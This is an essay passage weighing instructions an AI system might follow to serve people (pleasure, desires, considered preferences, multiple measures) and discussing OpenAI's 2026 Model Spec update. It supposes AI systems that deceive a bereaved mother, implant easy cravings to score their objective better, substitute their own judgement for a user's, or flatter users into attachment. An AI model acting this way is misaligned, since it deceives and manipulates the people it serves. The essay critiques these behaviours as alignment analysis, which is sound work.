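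Prior knowledge of human psychology could help an AI system interpret behavior. If a man opens a betting app thirty times a day, a system without that knowledge might infer that he values betting above almost everything else. A system with information about how cues trigger "wanting" would also consider whether cues are triggering his urge to bet, and might need fewer observations to reach the right explanation. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many findings in biology and psychology may not be reproducible, and propose a large effort to replicate the important ones first.

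Their proposal still requires a judgement about value. Their list of shared mammalian systems includes fear, rage and panic as well as care, and a brain scan cannot show which of these deserve encouragement. An AI that understood motivation could better predict how its actions would affect people, but its designers would have to decide which effects were good.

### Choosing an instruction

A system told to maximize pleasure will recommend the bath to Leo if it relies on his ratings, and coaching if it relies on his smiles. It will also have a reason to deceive people. If a woman's son has drowned at sea, hiding the news would spare her enormous pain, and the system would have to weigh that against whatever pain she would feel if she found out later.

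An instruction to satisfy desires would give the system a reason to tell her the truth, since she wants her son to be safe and wants to know if he is not. But a system can also change what people want. Suppose a woman has a desire of strength 6 to write a novel, and helping her write it would take a year. The system could instead give her a craving of strength 10 for something easy to supply, like Parfit's addictive drug, and satisfy it every morning. If each satisfied desire counts in proportion to its strength, the novel scores 6 and the craving scores 3,650, so the system would follow its instruction far better by creating the craving.

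Counting only what appeals to her would exclude the worst of these cravings, but attraction is harder to observe than behaviour. A system could also give people attractions that are easy to satisfy. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people's preferences change as they use technology, and so are not fixed targets for an AI system to discover. This applies to immediate urges, practical goals, commitments that are part of people's identity, and broad values. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to control how a system influences people's preferences over time, as well as check whether it satisfies them.

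The designers might tell the system to follow considered preferences, the ones a person would endorse after thinking carefully. For Leo, that means coaching. This instruction deals well with cravings, since most people who are trying to quit smoking do not endorse their urge to smoke. But wording can steer reflection. Kanwal and Tran mention a classic finding that people look more favourably on a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the two figures give the same information. A system that helps someone reflect has to choose some wording. And if it predicts what they would conclude instead of asking, it may replace their judgement with its own.

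The last option is to keep several measures, act when they agree, and ask the person when they conflict. The system would show Leo that he mostly watches videos but is gladder afterwards to have coached, and leave the decision to him. But constant questions are tiresome, and someone with an addiction may give one answer in the morning and another at night. Measures can also agree and still mislead. On the first day of Kirk's trial, people found the warm chatbots both more likeable and more engaging, and only later measurements revealed a problem.

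Even so, this seems the best of the four instructions. A system that follows a single measure will concentrate its effort where that measure is wrong, and it cannot detect the error from its own data. Other measures can at least reveal a conflict, provided the system keeps collecting them for long enough and does not try to influence the answers.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, none of which is happiness: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates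 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to combining considered preferences with deference to the person. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

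Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give models little help with difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed an instruction to love humanity when it cut guidance about style. He notes that the constitution its rival Anthropic wrote for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more than rules.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to say what they think people want to hear. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

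One of the changes could make sycophancy and attachment harder to avoid. OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules and wants a model's style to adapt to what people prefer. In Kirk's trial, people preferred a moderately warm chatbot, which was also the kind they became most attached to, and most of Ibrahim's volunteers chose the chatbot that agreed with them. OpenAI's commitment to human agency is a reason to avoid both problems, but to find out whether its models do, the company would have to follow the same users for weeks or months and ask about their lives outside the conversation.
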